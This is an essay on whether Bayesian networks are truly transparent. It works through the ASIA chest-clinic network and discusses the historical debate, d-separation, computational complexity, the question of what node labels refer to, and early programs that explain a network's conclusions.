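# Were Bayesian Networks Transparent? The Record of Explicit Probabilistic Models and Its Lessons for Interpretable AI

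## What a Bayesian network is and why it was called transparent

A Bayesian network is a probability model drawn as a diagram with numbers attached. Each node stands for an uncertain quantity, such as whether a patient has tuberculosis, and arrows connect quantities that bear directly on one another. The arrows may not form a loop. The node at an arrow's tail is a parent of the node at its head, and each node has a conditional probability table, which lists the node's probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. A node without parents needs only a prior probability. From the diagram and the tables, a program can calculate how likely each value of a quantity is, given the observed values of others.

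Statisticians and computer scientists developed Bayesian networks, also known at the time as belief networks or causal networks, in the 1980s, often with medical diagnosis in mind. These networks are the main example of explicit probabilistic models, in which the variables, links and probabilities are written down separately and can be inspected. Advocates have long called them transparent for this reason. But "transparent" has more than one meaning, and the difference is easiest to see in a network small enough to work through by hand.

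### The chest-clinic network

The usual teaching example is ASIA, an invented chest clinic that Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter (1988) used in *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures* to illustrate their method of calculation. The *asia* documentation page of bnlearn, a software package for such networks, quotes their story. Shortness of breath may come from tuberculosis, lung cancer or bronchitis, from several of them, or from none. A recent visit to Asia makes tuberculosis more likely, and smoking raises the risk of both lung cancer and bronchitis. A single chest X-ray does not distinguish lung cancer from tuberculosis, and neither does shortness of breath.

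The story becomes a network of eight yes-or-no nodes and eight arrows. One node, "tuberculosis or lung cancer", is a bookkeeping device that is true whenever at least one of the two diseases is present. It is included because both diseases affect the X-ray result in the same way.

| Node | Parents | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Visit to Asia | none | 0.01 |
| Smoking | none | 0.50 |
| Tuberculosis | visit to Asia | 0.05 after a visit, 0.01 otherwise |
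| Lung cancer | smoking | 0.10 for smokers, 0.01 for others |
| Bronchitis | smoking | 0.60 for smokers, 0.30 for others |
| Tuberculosis or lung cancer | tuberculosis, lung cancer | 1 if either is present, 0 if neither |
| Abnormal X-ray | tuberculosis or lung cancer | 0.98 if true, 0.05 if false |
| Shortness of breath | tuberculosis or lung cancer, bronchitis | 0.90 with both, 0.80 with bronchitis only, 0.70 with tuberculosis or cancer only, 0.10 with neither |

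These published figures are included as a worked example in two statistics programs, MultiBUGS and gRain. MultiBUGS's *Asia* and gRain's *The Asia (chest clinic) example* agree on every number they share. The 1% prior for a visit to Asia comes only from gRain, because the MultiBUGS version starts with a patient who has already visited.

The tables fix the probability of every possible patient through one formula, the factorisation:

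*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = ∏ *P*(*x*ᵢ | parents of *x*ᵢ)

The probability of a complete description is the product of each node's entry given its parents. For a non-smoker who has not been to Asia, has none of the three diseases, has a clear X-ray and breathes normally, the eight entries are 0.99, 0.50, 0.99, 0.99, 0.70, 1, 0.95 and 0.90, and their product is about 0.29.

The formula greatly reduces how many numbers the network needs. Eight yes-or-no quantities can combine in 256 ways, so a single table over all of them would need 255 independent numbers. bnlearn's *Bayesian Network Repository* lists ASIA with 18 parameters, four of which are the ones and zeros of the "either" node. The reduction is possible because some arrows are left out, and each missing arrow is an assumption about the world that can be wrong. For instance, leaving out an arrow from smoking to the X-ray means assuming that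 smoking affects the film only through disease.

### One update by hand

Before anyone examines the patient, the probability of lung cancer is an average over smokers and non-smokers, 0.50 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.055. The same calculation for tuberculosis gives 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0104. The two diseases are independent in this network until a test result comes in, so the probability that the patient has at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.055) × (1 − 0.0104) = 0.0648. The probability of an abnormal X-ray is then 0.98 × 0.0648 + 0.05 × 0.9352 = 0.110. More than two fifths of abnormal X-rays come from patients with neither disease.

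Now the X-ray comes back abnormal. An observed value of this kind is called a finding, and a probability that takes the findings into account is a posterior probability. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior for lung cancer:

*P*(lung cancer | abnormal X-ray) = 0.98 × 0.055 / 0.110 ≈ 0.489

The probability of tuberculosis rises to 0.092. Both diseases are now about 8.9 times as likely as before, because the film looks the same for either one. If a later test confirmed tuberculosis, the probability of lung cancer would drop back to 0.055, a pattern known as explaining away.

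The abnormal film also raises the probability of bronchitis, from 0.45 to 0.51, although no arrow connects the two. The film makes lung cancer more likely, a patient with lung cancer is more likely to be a smoker (the probability of smoking rises from 0.50 to 0.69), and smokers get bronchitis more often. This result isn't in the tables and has to be calculated from them, and a doctor who saw only the output might well wonder why a chest film affected the probability of bronchitis.

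### The case for calling it transparent

The Royal Statistical Society's journal printed the ASIA paper with about forty comments from statisticians and computer scientists. Kelly, in *Discussion of the Paper by Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter* (1988), opened them by remarking that the best argument for probability in expert systems would be to show it working. Judea Pearl, whose textbook on the subject appeared the same year, claimed more in the same discussion. He wrote that graphs let a statistician check quickly whether one dependency follows from others, and that "they serve as communication to pass structural information economically and naturally". Pearl saw the numbers as almost secondary to having the structure of an argument on paper, where a colleague could follow it.

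Two years later, Shwe, Middleton and colleagues, a Stanford-based team, stated the idea most plainly in *A Probabilistic Reformulation of the Quick Medical Reference System* (1990), which described QMR-DT, a network version of a large diagnostic program for internal medicine. Their first reason for wanting a probabilistic model was that with it "we make explicit our assumptions", both those in the medical knowledge and those in the method of calculation. They also expected a common language to help research groups share their models. They listed their assumptions, such as that diseases occur independently of one another and that findings are independent once the diseases are known, and admitted that some of them are false in some cases.

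That openness helped Shwe and colleagues explain an error in one of their test cases. The patient had a thyroid cancer, which the older program ranked second among its diagnoses and QMR-DT ranked 57th. They traced the error to a raised level of the hormone T3. The network's entry for the cancer did not include this finding, so it counted heavily against the correct diagnosis. The writers of the case had intended the contraceptive pill to explain the raised T3, but QMR-DT had no arrows between findings and so could not represent that link. The team could therefore identify the kind of arrow that was missing, but they had built the model themselves and looked for the problem only after it gave a wrong answer.

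*Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991), a survey for AI researchers, praised the "perspicuous" structure of influence diagrams, which are Bayesian networks with decisions and preferences added. *bnRep* (Leonelli, 2024), which presents a collection of more than 200 published networks, names explainability among the main reasons for the success of Bayesian networks. Leonelli writes that other models are black boxes, while Bayesian networks have "an intuitive, transparent structure" and can be used without deep knowledge of computing or mathematics. Pearl had been speaking of clarity to statisticians, and the QMR-DT team of clarity to fellow researchers, but by 2024 the claim had widened to include almost anyone.

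These arguments are all based on how the model is built, and none of the passages describes what happened when someone outside the project tried to read a network.

### The objection from rule-based systems

The builders of rule-based expert systems, the other main kind, had reason to think that probability was opaque by comparison. Their programs stored knowledge as if-then rules, and the best known, MYCIN, advised physicians on bacterial infections. A user could ask MYCIN "how" it had reached a conclusion and see the rules it had applied, or ask "why" it was requesting information and see the rule it was trying to use. This feature began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the project, reports that Edward Shortliffe had added a command to display the current rule in the programming language LISP. At weekly meetings, the group realized that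 showing a physician the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question. According to *The computer and clinical decision support* (1990), explanatory power had been a major attraction of the expert systems that then dominated the field.

Probabilistic programs had nothing as convenient. Henrion and colleagues, who favoured probability, cited Randall Davis, Anthony Gorry and Peter Szolovits for the complaint that formal, numerical inference fits badly with people's informal reasoning, which makes the results hard to explain in a form that users can understand and trust. Gorry had himself helped to build an early Bayesian program for diagnosing heart disease. In the same survey, Henrion and colleagues described a Bayesian program for acute abdominal pain that was right more than 90% of the time, compared with 65% to 80% for expert physicians, and noted that enthusiasm for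 such systems faded anyway. They suspected that poor user interfaces and a lack of fit with doctors' habits were the cause, and said that critics more often blamed the crude independence assumptions.

ASIA illustrates the complaint, because no single entry in its tables accounts for the 0.489. The figure depends on how many patients smoke, how common tuberculosis is and how often a healthy person's X-ray looks abnormal. If that false-alarm rate were 0.01 instead of 0.05, the same X-ray would put the probability of lung cancer at 0.74. A rule-based program can answer "how" with a short list of rules, but an accurate answer here would include most of the network. Lacave and Díez (2002), specialists in explaining these models, concede in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* that the main disadvantage of the approach is that it follows the norms of probability instead of imitating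 human reasoning, which makes its conclusions harder to explain.

To show that users cared about explanation, writers on the subject usually cite a questionnaire reported in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981). The 146 physicians who answered it were 85 who had signed up for a Stanford course on computers in medicine and 61 of the 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors who had received the form. They rated 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions scored highest, at 1.42, followed by access at any time and place (1.14) and some understanding of its own medical knowledge (0.99). Never making a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45, next to last. The course made the physicians more demanding overall but did not change their order of priorities. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that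 physicians would reject a system that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was.

The survey supports weaker conclusions than people have drawn from it. Lacave and Díez cite it as an experiment showing that physicians are very reluctant to take advice from a machine that they do not understand. But the physicians only rated statements about systems that most of them had never used; nobody took or refused any advice. The low score for accuracy does not show that accuracy mattered little to them, because the item described a program that *never* errs. Physicians who do not expect perfection may still want a program to be right as often as a good colleague, and none of the 15 items covered that. The sample was local and partly self-selected, and according to a footnote in the study, the results cannot be generalised with certainty to physicians nationally. The survey does establish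 that these doctors rated explanation above everything else on the list.

The advocates of probability replied that rules only looked clear. MYCIN did not require the prevalence of diseases. In effect, as Henrion and colleagues point out, it treated all infections as equally common before the evidence came in, although real diseases can differ in frequency by many orders of magnitude. That assumption was not written in any rule, so displaying the rules could not reveal it. Large rule bases also became hard to manage. In the 1988 discussion, David Hand of the Open University quoted an account of R1, a celebrated program for configuring computers, which had grown from 450 rules to about 7,000 and become unmanageable.

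### Auditable and explainable

By this point the two camps meant different things by a model that people can understand. Such a model may be auditable, meaning that a competent outsider can find its errors by inspecting it in a reasonable time, or explainable, meaning that its users can learn, in a form they understand, why it reached a given result. A system can have either property without the other. MYCIN could explain its advice rule by rule, but an assumption about prevalence remained hidden. ASIA's prevalences are in plain view, but users have to work out for themselves why an X-ray has raised the probability of bronchitis.

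The best early evidence that a network can be audited comes from the same printed discussion. Ian Pratt of the University of Manchester found a mistake in the ASIA network by looking at its graph. Two arrows leave the smoking node, one to lung cancer and one to bronchitis, and no arrow joins the two diseases. In the network, then, a smoker has the same chance of having bronchitis with or without lung cancer. Pratt objected that some smokers smoke more than others. A smoker with lung cancer has probably smoked heavily, and so is more likely than the average smoker to have bronchitis too.

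Some invented figures show why the fault is hard to find by checking the tables. Suppose that half of all smokers are heavy smokers, with an 18% chance of lung cancer and an 80% chance of bronchitis, and that for light smokers the chances are 2% and 40%. The averages are 10% and 60%, the same as in ASIA's tables. But 76% of smokers with lung cancer would have bronchitis, while the network gives 60%. Anyone checking the tables against hospital records, one entry at a time, would find every entry correct. The error is a missing arrow, which Pratt could see because the graph shows which arrows are absent.

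Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter agreed that he was right, and replied that they did not claim that either the structure or the probabilities were true. The predictions followed logically from "our explicit assumptions", so poor performance would cast doubt on those assumptions, and the modeller could then add a link or divide a category more finely. The transparency claim held up here in its strongest form, because an outsider read the model and named a specific fault, which Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter conceded. The network had eight nodes and dealt with matters that any educated person can follow.

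Other commentators doubted that people could read working systems this way. Frank Critchley of the University of Warwick counted 1,161 independent numbers in a modest 25-node part of MUNIN, a network for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders. He worried that any input, however unreliable, would produce output that looked precise: "What naive user is going to argue when 0.78653 flashes up?" Peter Cheeseman, an AI researcher at Moffett Field in California, asked whether the expert behind MUNIN had seen enough patients to justify so many figures, or was making them up. The authors answered that the numbers came largely from physiology and anatomy. That may well be so, but readers could not have known it from the tables, because a probability looks the same whether it comes from a thousand patients or a guess.

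Much less of the discussion was about explanation. D. L. Tritchler of the Ontario Cancer Institute commended Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter for caring about it and said it was critical to prove the explanatory power of their approach in applications. He found the flow of evidence through their calculation more complex than it would be in a simple tree. They suggested that a program might display that flow on the graph, and called explanation "a fascinating area to explore".

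Lacave and Díez later distinguished explaining the model, which means displaying its graph and tables, from explaining the reasoning, which means showing how particular findings led to a particular conclusion. The two tasks help each other. A reviewer who can follow the reasoning may notice when a network gets the right answer for the wrong reasons, and may find the faulty table when the answer is wrong. But displaying the graph and tables does not by itself explain the reasoning. In *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024) still use ASIA as their illustration, with its eight nodes and all its tables visible, and they write that even experts often find it hard to understand how the evidence in a Bayesian network produced the result.

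## What theory says can and cannot be read from a network

ASIA's graph and tables fit on one page and define the model completely. A reader might want to know five things about the model: which quantities are independent of which others, the individual numbers, how the findings lead to a conclusion, what each node refers to in the world, and where each number came from. The mathematics of Bayesian networks provides the independences and the numbers. It also determines every conclusion, but someone still has to calculate how the findings lead there. It doesn't cover what the nodes refer to or where the numbers came from.

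### Five things a reader might want

Much of the vocabulary for such distinctions comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), in which Lipton criticized researchers for calling models interpretable without defining the word. Lipton distinguished three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can use its inputs and parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning algorithm, for instance whether anyone can prove that training will converge to a single solution. Lipton was writing about programs trained to make predictions from examples and mostly left Bayesian methods aside, so these terms fit Bayesian networks only approximately.

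| What a reader might want | Does the formalism supply it? | Nearest notion in Lipton |
|---|---|---|
| Which quantities are independent | Yes, through a rule for reading the graph | None |
| The individual numbers | Yes, in the tables | Decomposability |
| The route from findings to conclusion | Only by calculation, which can be very long | Simulatability |
| What each node refers to | No, apart from a label | Decomposability, which takes it for granted |
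| Where each number came from | No | Algorithmic transparency, if an algorithm set the numbers |

The independences have no counterpart in Lipton's scheme, since an ordinary predictor does not come with a list of them. These independences are the most distinctive thing a Bayesian network offers.

The individual numbers are easy to look up, but their meaning depends on which variables the model includes and how it defines them. Lipton warned that the weights of a simple linear model can mislead. For example, vaccination may be associated with higher or lower flu risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity. Entries in a conditional probability table have the same weakness. ASIA's figure of 0.60 for bronchitis among smokers is right only while smoking is a single yes-or-no node. Splitting that node into the previous section's invented heavy and light smokers would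 replace 0.60 with 0.80 and 0.40.

A modeller can note the source of each table entry or give it a range, but the factorisation doesn't require either, so nobody could have answered Cheeseman's question about MUNIN from its tables. Lipton's algorithmic transparency would help only if an algorithm had set the numbers. Later writers sometimes use the term more loosely. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to models in which "the mathematical process from input to output is fully open". Every Bayesian network fits that description, and so does any neural network with published weights, because anyone can follow the calculations.

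### Reading independences off the graph

The simplest independence to read from a network is between a node and all other nodes that are not downstream of it, given the values of its parents. In ASIA, the X-ray result is independent of the other six nodes once the value of "tuberculosis or lung cancer" is known. Lung cancer is independent of bronchitis given smoking, the assumption that Pratt attacked.

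These statements imply many more, and the rule for finding them is called d-separation, where the "d" stands for "directional". To find out whether two quantities are independent, given whatever else is known, a reader traces every path between them, ignoring which way the arrows point. A path is closed in either of two cases:

- It passes through a known node where the two arrows do not meet head to head. Smoking is such a node on the path from lung cancer to bronchitis.
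- It passes through a node where two arrows do meet head to head, and neither that node nor anything downstream of it is known. "Tuberculosis or lung cancer" is such a node on the path between the two diseases.

If every path is closed, the two quantities are independent, whatever numbers the tables contain. A program can check this very quickly. *Computational Advantages of Relevance Reasoning in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Lin, 2013) uses d-separation and other fast tests to remove the parts of a large network that are irrelevant to a question. For the probability of lung cancer after an X-ray, such a program can discard bronchitis and shortness of breath, which is why the hand calculation in the previous section never used them.

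People have a harder time reading dependence from a network, partly because they have to follow whole paths. A visit to Asia and smoking are at opposite ends of the network and are independent before any test. An abnormal X-ray makes them dependent, though few doctors would look for a connection. The probability that the patient smokes is then 0.69 for someone who has not been to Asia and 0.64 for someone who has, because the visit makes tuberculosis a more likely explanation of the X-ray and smoking-related cancer a less likely one.

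Whether a given pair is related also changes as findings come in. For a smoker with no recorded symptoms, learning whether they have bronchitis does not change the probability of lung cancer. Once the patient reports shortness of breath, the probability of lung cancer is 0.15, and it falls to 0.11 if a test confirms bronchitis and rises to 0.42 if a test rules it out. So a reader cannot memorise a fixed list of related pairs. Eight nodes make 28 pairs, and any subset of the other six nodes may be known, which gives 1,792 questions about whether a pair is related. With 20 nodes there are about 50 million. ASIA's eight arrows store all those answers compactly, but a reader has to work each one out.

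### Explaining away

Tuberculosis and lung cancer show how easily a reader can go wrong. They start out independent, because every path between them contains an unknown node where arrows meet head to head. The abnormal X-ray opens one of these paths and raises the probability of lung cancer to 0.489. If a further test now confirms tuberculosis, Bayes' theorem gives

*P*(lung cancer | abnormal X-ray, tuberculosis) = (0.98 × 0.055) / (0.98 × 0.055 + 0.98 × 0.945) = 0.055

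The 0.98 cancels because a patient with tuberculosis has an abnormal film 98% of the time, with or without cancer. The film is therefore no longer evidence of cancer, and the probability of lung cancer returns to its starting value. If the test had ruled tuberculosis out, the second 0.98 in the denominator would have been 0.05, and the probability would have risen to 0.533.

No arrow joins the two diseases, so a reader who took a missing arrow to mean "no influence" would have left the probability of lung cancer at 0.489. Even a reader who had heard of d-separation might make the same mistake. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) also uses ASIA to illustrate explaining away, and summarises the rule in one sentence: two parents are independent unless their shared child is observed. That is enough for the paper's own example, in which the doctor learns directly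 that the patient has one of the two diseases. But an X-ray is one step downstream of the shared child, which is itself unobserved, so the one-sentence rule, applied literally, would wrongly leave the diseases independent.

The graph also does not show how strong a dependence is, or even whether it is positive or negative. Suppose the arrows ran from both diseases straight to the X-ray, and the film was abnormal in 98% of patients with both diseases, 10% of those with one and 5% of those with neither. The arrows would still meet head to head, but after an abnormal film, confirming tuberculosis would now *raise* the probability of lung cancer, from 0.11 to 0.36. The drop to 0.055 in the real ASIA comes from the ones and zeros in the table for "tuberculosis or lung cancer". Those entries also make the X-ray irrelevant to lung cancer in a patient with confirmed tuberculosis, an independence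 that the arrows do not show, since the path between the two is open.

### What the complexity results mean for a checker

Each of these calculations took a line or two, but in a larger network the route from findings to conclusion may be far too long for anyone to follow, and no method is likely to shorten it in every case. Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that exact inference, the calculation of a posterior probability, is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. A method that was fast on all networks would therefore prove that P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP can also be solved quickly. Whether P = NP was still an open question in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026).

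*Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (Park and Darwiche, 2011) illustrates the difficulty by turning any logical formula in yes-or-no variables into a network. Each variable becomes a node with probability 0.5. Each "and", "or" and "not" also becomes a node, with its inputs as parents and its truth table as the conditional probability table. The probability that the last node is true is the share of all combinations of values that satisfy the formula. For "neither *a* nor *b*, and not *c*", one combination in eight satisfies it, so the probability is 0.125. With 100 variables there are more than 10³⁰ combinations.

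No table in such a network needs more than four rows, and anyone could verify each in seconds. But a reviewer who had verified every table would still have to solve the formula to find out whether the last node can be true at all.

Approximate inference is also NP-hard in the worst case, as Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993. The result is listed in *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*, a summary from CNRS, the French national research centre. An estimate within any fixed factor of the truth would have to be zero when the truth is zero and positive otherwise, so it could also be used to solve the formula. Park and Darwiche cite later work by Dagum and Luby showing that approximation becomes manageable when there are few findings and no parameter is too close to zero. Medical networks will often fail the second condition, because rare diseases have tiny probabilities.

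Doctors may also want to know which combination of diseases is most probable, which is harder still to work out. The individual probabilities are not enough to determine it, even in ASIA. After the abnormal X-ray, lung cancer has a probability of 0.489 and tuberculosis 0.092, so each disease is more likely absent than present. But the most probable combination is lung cancer without tuberculosis, at 0.484, compared with 0.424 for neither disease.

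Specialists call this the MAP problem, for "maximum a posteriori". A program has to search through the combinations, and scoring even one may require a full inference. Park and Darwiche proved that the problem is complete for the class NP^PP, which covers searches of this kind and is thought to be much harder than NP. It is still NP-complete on polytrees, networks in which at most one path joins any two nodes and ordinary inference is usually easy. *New Results for the MAP Problem in Bayesian Networks* (2010) showed that the problem is hard even on polytrees of yes-or-no nodes with at most two parents each.

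A careful reviewer would ask whether the network is monotone, for example whether a worse symptom always makes a disease more probable, and whether adjusting chosen parameters could bring a result to a required value. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) places monotonicity in co-NP^PP and parameter tuning in NP^PP, and describes both as highly intractable. A reviewer can still test many cases and catch some errors, but guaranteeing that no combination of findings produces an absurd result becomes impractical in a large network.

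### Why sparse networks escape the worst case

These results all concern methods that must work on every possible network, and real networks are often much easier to handle. The difficulty of ordinary inference depends most on treewidth, which measures how far the graph is from being a tree.

The standard method removes the nodes one at a time. To remove a node, the program multiplies together all the tables that mention it and sums over the node's values, which leaves a new table over the nodes linked to it. The amount of computation depends mainly on the largest table that appears along the way. In ASIA, a program that first removes the visit to Asia, the X-ray, shortness of breath and smoking can finish without a table over more than three nodes, or eight entries. If it began with "tuberculosis or lung cancer" instead, its first table would cover six nodes and have 64 entries. The width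 of a removal order is the number of nodes in its largest table, minus one. The treewidth of the network is the smallest width that any order achieves, which is two for ASIA.

Park and Darwiche explain that the time needed grows in proportion to the number of nodes but exponentially with the treewidth. For yes-or-no nodes, each extra unit of treewidth doubles the size of the largest table. A sparse network with a thousand nodes and a treewidth of two therefore needs about a thousand small tables, which a computer can handle easily.

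*The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) reports that network engineers usually turn this into a rule of thumb by limiting the number of parents. The rule helps but doesn't guarantee a small treewidth. In a 30-by-30 grid of yes-or-no nodes, with arrows running only rightwards and downwards between neighbours, no node has more than two parents and no table has more than four rows. But the treewidth is at least 30, and removing the nodes one by one would require a table with over two billion entries. A reader can't always judge treewidth by eye either, since finding the best order for removing nodes is NP-hard, as the CNRS summary notes.

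Kwisthout and colleagues also argued that small treewidth is *necessary*, meaning that no algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks could be efficient on those with large treewidth. Their proof assumed the exponential time hypothesis, according to which 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that the hypothesis is false (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). The 2010 argument therefore rests on a false premise, but its conclusion may still be true. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) points out that, in general, refuting the hypothesis does not refute the results derived from it. Cooper's result did not depend on the hypothesis, and the new algorithms for 3-SAT still take more than polynomial time.

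The MAP problem needs more than a small treewidth to be tractable. According to Kwisthout (2015), it is tractable, for example, when the treewidth is small, each node has few possible values and the most probable combination has a high probability. The last condition is awkward for diagnosis, since a doctor is most likely to want help when several explanations are about equally probable.

Low treewidth helps a person checking a network's calculations by hand less than it helps a computer. A program can work through a thousand tables of eight entries in a moment, but a person would need several days. Lipton noted that simulatability could refer either to the size of a model or to the computation needed for one prediction. A decision tree, his example, may be enormous even though each prediction follows a single short path through it. Bayesian networks can have the opposite problem, because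 a model small enough to print on a page may need a calculation that nobody could finish by hand.

### Labels and what they refer to

Everything in the last three subsections would still be true if the nodes had no names. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, built an argument on this fact in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). He starts from a textbook network that looks easy to interpret, in which the season affects both rain and a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. A program that used this network would behave exactly the same if random strings replaced the words "rain" and "sprinkler", because the mathematics does not depend on them. The same graph could also describe something unrelated, such as how exercise and room temperature affect sleep.

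Wentworth grants that connecting labels to real objects is not the job of a causal model, but argues that interpretability is about making that connection. Researchers studying a neural network count it as a success to find a neuron that responds reliably to trees and nothing else. The equivalent task for a Bayesian network would be to erase the labels and work out from the rest what each node stands for, and he sees no reason to think this is any easier. Labels may even do harm by making people believe they know what a node means, a false confidence that unlabelled neurons do not encourage.

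ASIA passes the renaming test, as Wentworth predicts. With its nodes called N1 to N8, it still gives a probability of 0.489 for N4 after N7 comes up positive, and d-separation still works. A patient reader could reproduce every calculation without knowing that the subject was medicine. The renamed ASIA would be simulatable, but none of its parts would have an intuitive explanation. This is a problem for *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey that treats every simulatable model as decomposable too.

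However, the argument concerns only what the nodes refer to, which is one of the five things a reader might want. A reader can get the independences, the numbers and the route from the renamed network as easily as from the original. Labels don't affect the calculation, but they matter a great deal to anyone checking the model. Pratt could spot the missing arrow only because he knew something about smokers, and nobody could have raised his objection if the nodes had been called N4 and N5. A label also turns each table entry into a claim about the world, such as "10% of smokers have lung cancer", which a person can compare with hospital records.

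Pratt's case also gives Wentworth some support. The word "smoking" looked clear but covered two rather different groups of people. "A recent visit to Asia" is no better defined. Two clinics could disagree about which countries and how many months count, so they could enter the same patient differently and get different probabilities, even if the graph and the arithmetic had no errors.

One reply to Wentworth is that explicit models tend to be smaller. A later reviewer of the post compares a probabilistic model with *M* unlabelled parameters to a neural network with *N* that solves the same problem. If *M* is 5 and *N* is 5,000, the reviewer argues, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to interpret and the post's title is wrong. If *M* is a trillion and *N* a quadrillion, nobody can interpret either. The reviewer would have preferred a title saying that logical and probabilistic systems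 can be inscrutable too. A respondent doubts that *M* would usually be much smaller than *N*, arguing that flexible probabilistic models need about as many parameters as neural networks, and that a neat small model is available only when people already understand the process or the data are too noisy to support a richer one. If so, explicit models have their clearest advantage where people need the least help.

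Another reply is that anyone who uses a Bayesian network directly knows how it calculates its results. Each result follows from the tables by the rules of probability, so users can trace a wrong answer to a wrong table, a wrong arrow or a bug. If researchers took a neural network apart and discovered that it was carrying out a known method of inference on a large Bayesian network, they would regard this as a major advance, even if most of the nodes remained a mystery. Knowing the method of calculation is a real gain, but it does not tell users what the nodes represent.

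The most persuasive reply is that people who build a network by hand begin with concepts they already have. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter included a node in ASIA to represent tuberculosis and chose its numbers accordingly, so nobody had to discover what it meant. Nobody assigns a meaning to a trained neuron in this way. Wentworth is still right that the node's name does not prove it tracks tuberculosis, and that the only way to find out is to compare it with real cases, as one would with a neuron. But the builder of a network knows which comparison to make. That advantage disappears if an algorithm invents the nodes, and may also disappear if the network is very large. Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, considers an AI whose programmers wrote in facts such as "tires are usually black" by hand. There are many kinds of tyre, some are not black, and muddy ones do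 not look black. Byrnes argues that source code covering the whole world in this much detail would be so long and complicated that it would be basically inscrutable.

Wentworth's argument therefore refutes the idea that the formalism itself makes a model meaningful. But it fails as a comparison between a small hand-built network and a trained neural network, because the hand-built one has fewer numbers, a known method and concepts that its readers share.

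No theorem can show whether those advantages are enough for actual readers. D-separation gives the correct answer about tuberculosis and lung cancer, but we cannot use it to predict how many doctors would get it right by looking at the graph. Complexity theory puts limits on algorithms, but a person may lose track of a network that a computer can handle easily, or may manage well with a large one by looking only at the relevant part. To find out how often readers make mistakes, and whether a good explanation prevents them, researchers would have to test real networks on their intended users.

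## Programs that explain a network's conclusions

In their 2002 review, Lacave and Díez argued that Bayesian networks need good explanations even more than rule-based systems did, because Bayesian networks tend to be more accurate than systems that imitate experts but reason in ways more foreign to users. In practice their explanations were worse, and the review found that most expert systems and software packages of the time offered poorer explanations than the rule-based MYCIN had.

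"A Review of Explanation Methods for Bayesian Networks" (Lacave and Díez, 2002) sorted existing methods by whether they explain the model, the reasoning or the evidence. To explain the evidence, a program looks for values of the unobserved quantities that would account for the findings, such as the disease causing a fever.

### Putting the model into words

The simplest way to explain a network is to draw it, but drawings become hard to read as networks grow, so some packages let users collapse a group of nodes into one. Text can state things that a drawing leaves implicit. *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel 2013, first published in 1990) describes a program called QIQ that turns entries in probability tables into sentences. The paper's running example is Harry, who starts to sneeze in a new acquaintance's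 house and wonders whether he has a cold or is allergic to a cat. QIQ prints lines such as "Cold is very unlikely (p=0.08)".

The table for sneezing in this network uses a noisy-OR, a rule that builds a large probability table from one number per cause by assuming that the causes act independently. QIQ expresses this assumption in plain English as "Cold does not affect the tendency of allergy to cause sneezing". A doctor might well object to that sentence after accepting the same assumption in a column of figures. The program also describes the leak probability, the chance that an effect occurs when every cause in the model is absent, by mentioning "other" causes of paw marks besides the cat and the dog.

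Words for probabilities are less reliable. Henrion and Druzdzel note that nuclear safety engineers and physicians mean different things by "uncommon", which is why QIQ can print the number beside the phrase. They also cite an experiment in which people's choice of phrases like "much more likely" depended more on the difference between two probabilities than on their ratio. Someone who chose by difference would use the same mild phrase for the rise in the probability of tuberculosis from 0.010 to 0.092 after ASIA's abnormal X-ray as for a rise from 0.45 to 0.53, although the risk of tuberculosis has gone up about ninefold.

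### Adding up the evidence

To explain the reasoning, a program can give each finding a score. The usual score is the weight of evidence, the logarithm of how many times more probable the finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem turns these scores into a sum:

log-odds of *H* after the finding = log-odds of *H* before + log [ *P*(finding | *H*) / *P*(finding | not *H*) ]

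The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A finding has a positive weight if it raises these odds, a negative weight if it lowers them, and a weight of zero if it is irrelevant. Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing about 60 diseases of the lymph nodes, used such weights to draw bars showing how strongly each possible value of a feature favoured one disease over another.

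In ASIA, the effect of an abnormal X-ray alone on the probability of lung cancer has a short and exact explanation. Before any evidence, lung cancer has a probability of 0.055, or log-odds of −2.84 (with natural logarithms). An abnormal X-ray has a probability of 0.98 in patients with lung cancer and 0.0597 in those without it. The ratio of these two probabilities is 16.4, and its logarithm is 2.80. Adding 2.80 to −2.84 gives log-odds of −0.04, which is a probability of 0.489.

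A problem arises when a further test confirms tuberculosis. The two diseases are independent before any test, so tuberculosis considered alone has a weight of zero for lung cancer. But after the X-ray, tuberculosis explains away the X-ray result and lowers the probability of lung cancer back to 0.055, a weight of −2.80.

| | Each finding alone | X-ray entered first | Tuberculosis entered first |
|---|---|---|---|
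| Abnormal X-ray | +2.80 | +2.80 | 0 |
| Confirmed tuberculosis | 0 | −2.80 | 0 |
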